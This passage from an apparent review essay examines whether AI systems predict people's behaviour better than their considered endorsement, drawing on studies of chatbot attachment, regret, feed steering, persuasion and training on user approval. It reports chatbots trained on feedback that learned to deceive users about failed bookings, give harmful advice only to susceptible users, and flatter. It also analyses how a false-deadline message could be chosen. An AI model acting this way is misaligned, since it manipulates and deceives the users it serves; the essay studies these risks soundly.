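In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Over the month, sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster. Participants did not find the warm versions more helpful, and a month of talking to them brought no measurable improvement in emotional or social health.

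A developer who compared these chatbots in a single session, as often happens in training on user feedback, would therefore overestimate how engaging people would find the warm ones a month later. But people liked a moderately warm version best and were also most attached to it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 already had a little over half of that version's added warmth.

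Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their own wanting and liking rose or fell over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Nearly a quarter of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. The table covers all five versions, including the cold ones, and counts even a slight rise or fall. Wanting and liking usually moved together. Wanting rose for about 68% of people and liking fell for about 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the trends were unrelated, rather than nearly a quarter. The warm versions made the combination more common. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person showed both changes. When the warm version also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed politics, there was about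 one additional person for every 11.

Sadness at parting from the AI is an imperfect measure of wanting it. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some of it may have been the ordinary sadness of a goodbye. The researchers also tested behaviour by letting people either finish the study immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI. About 44% stayed, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left.

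Nobody asked the participants whether they approved of their attachment. People often grow closer to a friend after the excitement has worn off, usually without regretting it. Kirk and colleagues reply that people should also feel increasingly understood as a friendship deepens, whereas participants felt less understood over the month, with a faster decline for the warmer versions. This makes the attachment look less healthy, but doesn't show that participants would reject it on reflection. The trial is better evidence that first impressions poorly predict later enjoyment than that people disapproved of what they had come to want.

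### Conversations that users rate highly

Users sometimes approve of conversations that may be leading them away from their own values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such conversations among 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

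The researchers call a person *disempowered* in a situation when the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm, on a scale from none to severe. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

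| Kind of harm | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments that aren't the user's own | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | The user hands over many decisions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

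About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for every kind of harm. People might like these conversations because Claude agrees with them, or because they want someone else to decide. The ratings don't show which reason applies, or how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

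Users mostly expressed regret after they had acted. In around 50 conversations, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them on, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately, feeling that the words weren't theirs or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Rated conversations with signs of this kind of harm were far less likely than average to get a thumbs up.

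Most users who had taken on false beliefs didn't regret it. Some had ended relationships, cancelled subscriptions or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and most still held the beliefs. Conversations with signs of this harm got more thumbs up than average. On the informed-preference account, this approval is weak evidence of endorsement, because the users didn't know the most relevant fact, that their beliefs were false. A system that learned to avoid whatever people later complain about would miss these cases.

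The contrast comes partly from the method. The researchers used expressions of regret to identify harmful actions, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. They could also see regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and mentioned it, so they would usually miss regret that came days later.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores a chatbot's replies during post-training, on 360 artificial prompts. It had been trained to recognise helpful, honest and harmless replies, but picking the replies it scored highest did not substantially change how often Claude took over a decision that belonged to the user.

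### Predicting regret before it happens

If regret is a sign that someone doesn't endorse what they did, a system that could predict regret might step in beforehand. Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly students, through 1,445 sessions on social media over a week. After a session, participants rated how much they regretted it and said whether they had spent more or less time than intended. Their phones recorded which apps they used, and a cheap smartwatch recorded their heart rate, skin temperature and movement.

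Using an app for longer than intended predicted regret better than session length did. In separate models, the gap between intended and actual use had a coefficient of 0.76, compared with 0.36 for session length. With both in one model, the coefficients were 0.72 and 0.18. Half of all sessions lasted less than 90 seconds, so an app that only adds up screen time would miss many of the sessions people regretted.

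Regret was also higher at night, even after allowing for the longer sessions people had then. This fits the example of the woman watching television at midnight, since she loses more when another episode replaces sleep than when it replaces an empty half hour. Some participants also said they regretted sessions they had started to avoid a task, and that they had known this from the beginning.

Participants reported what they had intended after the session, at the same time as their regret. Someone who feels bad about an hour on YouTube may decide afterwards that they had meant to stay for ten minutes, which could account for part of the strong relationship.

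The researchers then tried to predict, before a session began, whether a participant would regret it more than their typical session. They used only data from the phone and watch, since neither device can detect how long someone intends to stay. They scored the predictions by how often the program ranked a more regretted session above a less regretted one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Person whose regret the program had to predict | Phone only | Phone and watch |
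|---|---|---|
| Someone whose other sessions it had trained on | 73% | 74% |
| Someone new | 54% | 56% |

For a new user, the predictions were hardly better than guessing. The figures for familiar users are probably too high, because the researchers shuffled each person's sessions before dividing them into training and test sets. The program could therefore train on sessions from the same day as those it predicted. With both devices, its most useful clues were the day of the week, the previous day's screen time and step count, and the current day's screen time. In a study lasting about a week, these clues nearly identify the day. The program may therefore have partly learned which days went badly, and an assistant couldn't know that in advance.

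The program used conventional statistics, so a language model that could read the user's calendar or messages might do better. A simpler improvement would be to ask people how long they mean to stay when they open the app. Ahmed and colleagues left such questions out because they wanted a system that works without interrupting anyone, but an interruption can itself be useful. In an earlier experiment they cite, 280 people used a tool that made them wait briefly before an app opened and let them cancel. These people opened the apps 57% less often over six weeks.

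Timers and blockers that interrupt people later seem to work less well. Participants dismissed them, learned to ignore them or kept scrolling out of defiance. One said they would have stopped out of boredom, but seeing the blocker made them continue. Correctly predicting regret is therefore not enough to help someone, because a badly timed reminder can prolong the session.

### Asking people while they scroll

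*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people what they want within the feed of YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short videos. A user tells Compass what to show more of or avoid, and a language model turns each request into a list of relevant content. If someone watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, Compass might suggest avoiding video games. It asks the user when it isn't clear whether a video fits a request, and it periodically summarises what the user has been watching.

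It then changes the feed to fit the answers. It hides videos the user wants to avoid. If too few of the requested videos appear, it searches for some in the background and simulates watching and liking them, so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more. If that works too slowly, Compass inserts suitable videos directly.

Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven others, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Users of the simpler version could make the same kinds of request, but they had to leave the feed to do so, got no prompts, and had to restart the adjustment themselves when the feed drifted.

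| | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing requests, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed matching requests for more | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watching time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

One user of the simpler version forgot that it existed. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with only 15 people these differences could be due to chance. Compass was not significantly better at helping users avoid unwanted content, perhaps because the simpler version could hide it too.

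The better match may come more from automatic adjustment than from reflection. It was high from the start and stayed about level as people refined their requests, whereas it should have improved if they had gradually worked out what they wanted. Barua and colleagues call the requests reflective preferences, but participants made many of them in immediate response to a video. Nobody checked a few weeks later whether the participants still endorsed them.

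Most requests also concerned topics, such as the history of the Beatles or restaurants in New York, and few concerned habits, such as how long or how compulsively to watch. Compass could easily help the woman at midnight find more of the programmes she values, but she might still stay up until two in the morning watching them.

### Why a bad feed does not prove bad predictions

These studies show systems delivering things that people don't want, stop enjoying or regret. The systems may do this because their developers gave them an objective other than endorsement, so the results don't show that they can't predict what people would endorse.

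Suppose two companies rank the videos in their feeds by predicted viewing time. One has a model that perfectly predicts which videos each user would endorse watching, but doesn't use it for ranking because viewing time brings in advertising money. The other has no model of endorsement. Their users could see the same videos and have the same regrets, so an audit of the two feeds couldn't show which company has the model.

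Compass provides some evidence that the objective matters. After the trial, participants judged whether 408 videos from their feeds fitted requests they had written. Compass's matching methods would rank a fitting video above an unfitting one about 84% to 88% of the time, so recognising what people had asked for was not the main obstacle, at least for topics. Users of the simpler version had made similar requests, but only a fifth of the videos they saw matched, largely because nothing kept steering the feed towards those requests. But recognising a topic is much easier than predicting what somebody would endorse, and Ahmed and colleagues' near-chance results for new users suggest that predicting regret can be hard even when it is the objective.

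The chatbot studies don't settle whether language models predict what people do better than what they would endorse. In the British trial, the researchers set the warmth of each version, so it didn't test whether the model could predict who would become attached. Claude wrote some of the messages that users regretted sending, and it might have predicted the regret if asked, but we can't tell from the transcripts.

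Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, similarly distinguish what recommenders could evaluate from what they do evaluate. An app may send someone across town to a popular restaurant without estimating whether they would have been happier at a nearby café. Uğurel and Yabe propose a recommender that makes no suggestion, or a safer one, when a trip seems unlikely to be worth making. They test it on simulated travellers because nobody can observe the evening a person would otherwise have had.

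The right fix depends on whether the objective or the prediction is at fault. A company that already predicts endorsement well can improve its feed by ranking with those predictions, but if its predictions are poor, the same change would replace a record of what people watched with a bad guess about what they would approve of.

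## Why such a gap could favour manipulation

A system that predicts people's responses well but predicts poorly what they would endorse might do more harm than waste their time, because it might drift towards *manipulation*. Manipulation here means influencing what a person does or believes by means the person would reject on reflection. The argument for this has five steps.

1. To steer what someone does, a system needs to predict how that person will respond to the things it might say or show.
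2. To serve that person, it also needs to predict which kinds of influence they would endorse.
3. Suppose that its predictions of responses are accurate and its predictions of endorsement are poor.
4. If it searches for the action with the best predicted result, it will find actions that really do work on people, but it may be wrong that they would approve.
5. Some of the actions it picks will therefore be manipulative, and its developers will have no reliable way to tell which.

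The third step is only a supposition, because the evidence that models predict behaviour better than endorsement is mixed. The fourth step matters most to the argument, and an invented example shows what that step depends on.

### Choosing between three messages

A budgeting assistant is trying to get a man to save £50 a month. It can explain what the money would earn, remind him that he once said he wanted a deposit for a flat, or tell him, falsely, that the offer ends tonight. Suppose that a message scores 1 if he signs up and later endorses the way the assistant persuaded him, −1 if he signs up and later objects, and 0 if he doesn't sign up. If *c* is the chance that he signs up and *e* is the chance that he then endorses it, the message is worth

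*c* × *e* − *c* × (1 − *e*) = *c*(2*e* − 1)

on average.

| Message | Signs up (*c*) | Endorses it (*e*) | Value | Estimated value if every *e* is 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Reminder | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| False deadline | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.48 | 0.21 |

An assistant with accurate estimates sends the reminder. One that can't predict endorsement at all might estimate it at the average, 0.63, for every message. It would then rank the messages only by sign-ups and send the one with the false deadline.

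Partial knowledge helps, but only to a limited extent, because a language model can consider many messages and needs to misjudge only one. The assistant picks the deadline message whenever it estimates *e* for that message at above about 0.69, when the true value is 0.20. Suppose it makes an error that large only one time in twenty. If it considers 50 misleading messages and its errors are independent, the chance that it rates at least one highly enough to pick it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar effect in systems that write several replies and send the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies leads to more extreme top scores, and overestimates are concentrated among those scores.

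Errors in predicting who signs up do much less damage. As long as the assistant knows that the man would probably object to the deadline, that message has a negative value however well it works. At worst, a bad estimate of *c* makes the assistant send the explanation instead of the reminder.

The example assumes that the misleading message works best. If the reminder had got the most sign-ups, an assistant that could not predict endorsement at all would still have sent it. The example also assumes that the assistant acts on its estimates without allowing for their uncertainty. A designer could make it discount uncertain estimates, or forbid false statements outright, which would rule out the false deadline without any prediction. Rules against exaggeration or omission are harder to write.

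A helpful assistant also needs to know who will sign up. If it considered only endorsement, it would send the explanation, and the man would be less likely to save anything. A doctor who wants patients to finish their antibiotics has to predict who will stop early. So skill at predicting behaviour isn't a sign of manipulation, and making models worse at it would also make them less useful.

Companies already know that a score can improve while what it is meant to measure gets worse. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to raise engagement. For the twelfth version, a program trained to predict preferences scored the new replies higher in about 71% of comparisons, but real users engaged less. Meta found out because it tests engagement on live users for a week at a time. A company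 that made the same mistake about endorsement would have no such test to reveal it.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues described the best-known experiment on this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already been through safety training and behaved almost entirely well at the start.

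Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harm wherever harm earned approval. It encouraged users who wanted support for taking drugs or committing violence. When a flight-booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one. It also agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. The rest approved of good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful advice almost only to them. This information described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't rely on that description.

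The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change, and when only 2% of users were susceptible they showed none at all.

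This strongly supports the fourth step, since a search for approval did find manipulation that worked. It is less informative about the gap, because the chatbot's objective, like that of a feed ranked by viewing time, left out endorsement. The chatbot initially discouraged drug use, so it presumably had some idea that users would regret it, but training overrode that.

Training may also distort a model's estimate of what people would endorse. When Williams and colleagues let the trained chatbot reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. They had not trained it on such reasoning. This is weak evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not be what drives its answer. But if the reasoning does reflect the model's estimates, the errors in *e* aren't random. They favour whatever earned approval,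 so a misleading message would get through far more often than one time in twenty.

The main follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the setting. It trained 11 models on three of the same tasks, with half of the simulated users susceptible. It measured how much more harmfully each model treated the susceptible users than the others, then correlated this difference with model size. A positive correlation means that the difference was greater in larger models.

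| Task | How the model could tell who was susceptible | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A description of the user | −0.84 |
| Advice on risky actions | The user's writing style | +0.81 |
| Political questions | The user's writing style | +0.72 |

The first two tasks are otherwise much alike, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the second task step by step to find out why the correlations differed. Telling the models to act as a therapist removed the positive correlation. The correlation became nearly as negative as in the therapy task only after they had also added descriptions of the users and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models are better at heeding an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that they want reassurance and exploiting that. So a better model of the user can make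 a chatbot more careful or more harmful.

Safety training mattered more than size in the therapy task. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. But a developer couldn't have picked out the risky models in advance, because three of the Qwen models treated both kinds of user alike at the start, and one of them ended up worse than much smaller models.

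Both experiments used simulated users and models that are small by current standards. The problems reported with real users are milder than a chatbot recommending drugs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions, which users often give as they say goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye repeatedly. According to Nie and colleagues at Meta, users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so a program that predicts thumbs up learns to favour flattery. They decided against training directly on such predictions and used them only to help select training examples.

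In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, increased in nine of ten comparisons, but the rates were mostly small. For one Llama model, false or misleading sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. In 925 comparisons, real people preferred that model's new pitches to its old ones 56.2% of the time. An increase of a third of a percentage point can't explain a lead that large, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing, which customers may not mind.

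### Ratings before and after the outcome

If approval in the moment is the problem, developers could ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one version on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the chat. They trained the other on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing a language model's simulation of what they would buy and whether it would meet their needs.

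The version trained on immediate ratings learned to make customers optimistic. When one customer needed a television with 8K resolution, this version claimed that two of the three televisions had it. The other version correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people. Each got a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and saw a list of products with the features hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the features and the price, and then buy something or leave. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

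| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would think the two chatbots equally good. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly that ordinary post-training rewards models for seeming supportive within a single session, while developers seldom measure what happens to users later.

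The hindsight method also shows how predicting behaviour can help people, because it has to simulate what a customer will buy before it can evaluate the advice.

Hindsight is still only part of endorsement. The participants judged purchases against a requirement the researchers had given them, and they were sure to learn the simple fact they were missing. But a person who stays up late already knows the facts, and most of the Claude users who took on false beliefs never found out. Hindsight ratings could reward bad advice in both cases.

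A chatbot might also learn to influence how people judge it in hindsight. Liang and colleagues partly prevent this by simulating an outcome that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. But it could still change the customer's standards. If it convinced her that nobody really needs 8K, she would later rate it well even though it sold her the wrong television.

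*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested the models that Liang and colleagues had trained on immediate ratings, and found that this training systematically made them more indifferent to the truth. That fits the idea that a model learns which statements please people and makes them whether or not they are accurate.

### Many arguments or a model of the person

The first step of the argument is that steering someone requires a good model of how that person responds. Experiments on persuasion give reason to doubt that this model has to be very specific to the person.

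In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The AI was still more persuasive, and it remained so after 43 of the debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have said in their place. The table shows how far each persuader fell short of the AI, in points of agreement on a 100-point scale.

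| Persuader | Average reply | Delay before replying | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 words | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 words | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 words | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| AI without limits | 294 words | under 1 second | – |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in how persuasive the groups were.

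So the AI seems to have won by supplying more arguments. It had little chance to learn about the people it talked to, since they were strangers and a typical conversation lasted six exchanges. The AI's lead was also statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, so the lead didn't come from a few unusually susceptible groups.

The researchers offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade better, and one bears directly on the first step. With 37 claims, a persuader is more likely to hit on one that a given listener finds convincing, so a system that can make that many doesn't have to predict which will work.

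The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers did, and this time it was told to give facts about what individual donations achieve. Each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had spent several years raising money for. Compared with a chat about something else, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI an extra 21 pence.

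Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday manipulation. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. Participants who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences from it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

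Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts amount to about 1 percentage point for the quiet persuasion and 21 for the conversation.

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But people who did see the arguments hardly changed their views either. Velez and colleagues estimated the effect on them at 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden attempt included 54 words on basic income, while the open chatbot used 212.

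A familiar chatbot that wrote a few sentences therefore did much worse than an unfamiliar one that made a full case. This fits the results on debaters, but it isn't a clean test of personal knowledge, because Velez and colleagues didn't tell the chatbot to tailor its arguments to what it knew about each user. They note that earlier research on tailored political messages also found modest effects. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people complied most when a message appealed to authority or emotion, and suggests that susceptibility depends more on the wording and the situation than on a fixed trait of the user.

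These results weaken the first step but may make the argument as a whole more worrying. If general knowledge of people is enough to steer them, a system can become good at steering without learning much about any one person. Serving the man with the savings account would still require knowledge of what he in particular would endorse. The digital twins and the simulated choices between lives suggest that models are much better at predicting the average than the individual, so they may already have most of the knowledge needed to steer people but lack much of what they would need to serve them.

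Persuasion by argument isn't necessarily manipulation. Most people would accept being persuaded by accurate facts, and in DeliberationBench, ordinary conversations with models moved opinions in roughly the directions that deliberative polls had. But persuasive claims needn't be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, and that the number of false claims people heard had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. So aiming only to persuade would not steer a system towards true claims, and someone who later learned that the claims were false would probably object.

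The effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. This fading limits the harm, but we can't tell from it whether people had rejected the arguments or just forgotten them.

Users also push back to some extent. In the eight-week experiment, people whose chatbot argued against them found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also compared quiet and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, using a program that predicts which replies users prefer. It predicted that users would prefer the quiet ones. Training on approval should therefore discourage a chatbot from arguing with its users and encourage it to agree with them, as happened with the simulated users who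 had extreme political views. People are less likely to notice or complain about a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Motives, ideals and questions

None of these persuasion experiments shows that a chatbot would try to manipulate anyone by itself, because the researchers told it to persuade. A model could be very capable of manipulation and almost never attempt it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how well a model's manipulation works separately from how readily the model uses manipulative tactics, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries.

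The argument requires a goal that the response helps to achieve, though not anything like a wish to manipulate. A false deadline is useful to the budgeting assistant only if getting the man to sign up serves such a goal. The goal can come from a company that earns a fee, a campaign that wants votes, or a training process that rewards approval. The booking chatbot had no incentive to deceive travellers until its training rewarded deception.

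For the same reason, closing the gap wouldn't be enough to prevent manipulation. A gym that knows only what people do can't tell the person who buys a membership and then doesn't exercise from someone who never cared about fitness. A gym that also knows their ideals can pick out the people who most want to be fit and are least likely to turn up, and sell them a long contract. It predicts both behaviour and endorsement very well, and profits from the difference between them. Accurate knowledge of what people would endorse protects them only if the system aims to do what they would endorse, and it makes a system with other aims more dangerous.

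The gap still matters because a developer who wants to serve users but can't predict what they would endorse will sometimes manipulate them by accident, as the table of messages shows. Better predictions of endorsement would help those users. A developer who wants to exploit users will manipulate them whether or not it can predict what they would endorse, and better predictions could harm them.

A well-meaning system could avoid much of the prediction by asking. The budgeting assistant could offer to send reminders or set deadlines and let the man choose. It is unclear whether training encourages this. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that users seldom gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question and usually waited for the final answer, so programs that predicted thumbs up came to score long answers higher than questions. In a study by Eshuijs and colleagues, simulated users gave higher ratings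 to replies that asked a question in both tasks that involved advice. Meta's real users are the better evidence, but they were chatting with characters for fun and may have had less patience for questions than someone seeking advice.

Asking users also has to be one of the system's goals. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude risked taking over their judgement, so their approval won't reliably teach a model when to hand a decision back. An assistant that gains from each sign-up can also choose its questions, like its messages, to get more sign-ups. It could ask people whether they would like to own a flat one day, to which nearly everyone will say yes, and treat that answer as permission for the false deadline.

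## How the gap could be measured

Developers who want to avoid accidentally manipulating people need to know how well their models predict what people would endorse, and whether the models are better at predicting what people do. No published study appears to test both kinds of prediction on the same people and decisions, but a few studies from 2026 include parts of such a test.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the gap. It presents BITE, a browser extension that has people rate a chatbot's advice twice. After a conversation about travel, shopping, homework or one of six other topics, the user rates how accurate, relevant and trustworthy the reply was. If the user later opens an email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the old conversation and collects a new rating. Users can also share a record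 of the websites they visited in between.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in a reply changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force.

Of five qualities, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 21% of the time. Nobody asked a model to predict either rating. An email shows only that the person may have acted on the advice.

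In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had 178 experienced advice-givers rank six replies to someone's problem twice, once by what the person would want now and once by what would help the person make progress. The two rankings gave nearly the same results. Three models trained to imitate human advice outranked the standard model 23% to 25% of the time on what the person would want, and 25% to 26% of the time on what would help. The imitations may have been worse by both measures, or the raters may have made their answers consistent because they gave both in one sitting. The raters were also guessing what strangers would want and what would help them.

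Ahmed and colleagues had a log of people's phone sessions and a record of how people later judged them, but their program predicted only regret.

### The same people and the same decisions

A complete study could go like this:

1. Researchers compile a file on each person, with an interview and a record of earlier choices.
2. Each person makes a set of real choices, such as £10 today or £13 in two weeks, a thriller or a documentary that evening, and a £5 bonus for themselves or for a charity.
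3. Two weeks later, everyone makes the same choices again.
4. A week after that, each person reads a short, balanced briefing on each choice, writes down a reason for each option, sleeps on it, and says which option they would stand by.
5. Two weeks later, everyone goes through the same reflection again.
6. A model reads the file and predicts, in separate conversations, what the person chose in step 2 and what the person endorsed in step 4.

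The second round of choices comes before any reflection, because thinking carefully about a choice may change how someone makes it next time. The two intervals are equal because people usually become less consistent as time passes.

The file should contain as much evidence about considered judgements as about actions. A list of purchases would favour predictions of behaviour, just as the interviews in Park and colleagues' study favoured survey answers. The file also shouldn't contain the answer. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises this problem for models that predict a patient's wishes from their emails and other digital records. Doctors can read any relevant evidence of the patient's wishes for themselves, and without such evidence the model can at best predict what similar people tend to want. Researchers could therefore score cases where the file contains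 a direct statement separately from the rest.

A second version of the test would also give the model the person's choice, then ask it to predict what they endorsed. An assistant that has information about a user's habits is usually in this position. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), no model could reproduce participants' initial opinions, but some predicted the changes in opinion without detectable bias once they were given each person's initial opinion.

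The wording of the behaviour question also matters. Kang and colleagues expect more reliable answers from asking what a simulated person just did than from asking what they will do. They point out that people who write about what they will do are usually expressing an intention, which they may never carry out. Accounts of what people have done are also very common in the training text.

### Calculating the gap

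The simplest formula is the difference between two normalised accuracies:

gap = (behaviour accuracy ÷ behaviour retest consistency) − (endorsement accuracy ÷ endorsement retest consistency)

Suppose every choice has two options. The model predicts 72% of what people do, and people repeat their choices 80% of the time. It predicts 63% of what they endorse, and they repeat those judgements 84% of the time. The table shows four ways to calculate the gap from these invented results.

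| Method | Behaviour | Endorsement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Chance removed | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Chance removed, best possible predictor as the ceiling | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Majority answer removed | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.08 |

The simple ratio gives a model a lot of credit for guessing. A coin toss is right half the time, so it would score 0.5 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.63, on behaviour and 0.60 on endorsement. The second method subtracts chance first:

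(accuracy − 0.5) ÷ (retest consistency − 0.5)

This is 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73 for behaviour and 0.13 ÷ 0.34 = 0.38 for endorsement. On behaviour, the model covers nearly three-quarters of the distance from guessing to people's own consistency, but on endorsement it covers well under half.

The third method replaces retest consistency with a stricter ceiling, the score of an ideal predictor. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes this score from that of a typical human rater, whose answers contain noise. An ideal predictor always names the option a person usually chooses, so its score can exceed the person's own retest consistency. In this example, it would be right 89% of the time on behaviour and 91% on endorsement.

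Those figures assume that everyone is equally consistent. If some people always answer the same way and others answer at random, the ceiling is the retest consistency itself. Real groups are somewhere in between, so the true gap in this example could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.42. Some people will also have changed their minds between sittings, which is why *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats human retest consistency as a lower bound on reliability.

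The last row of the table also assumes that 70% of people make the more common choice, while their considered judgements divide 55 to 45. A program that always names the majority answer would then predict behaviour correctly 70% of the time, and the model's 72% is hardly better. Replacing 0.5 in the formula with 0.70 gives 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.20 for behaviour, and replacing it with 0.55 gives 0.08 ÷ 0.29 = 0.28 for endorsement, so the gap is now negative.

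The second method removes only chance, so its result includes the model's ability to predict what most people do. The fourth method removes the majority answer to measure how well the model predicts the individual, which an assistant needs to do to serve someone unusual. Researchers should choose their main formula before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the gap the sign they prefer.

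Sample size also matters. With 1,000 independent decisions, the margin of error on the chance-corrected gap of 0.35 would be about ±0.15. With 71 decisions, the number of double ratings in BITE, it would be more than ±0.5.

### What a model has to beat

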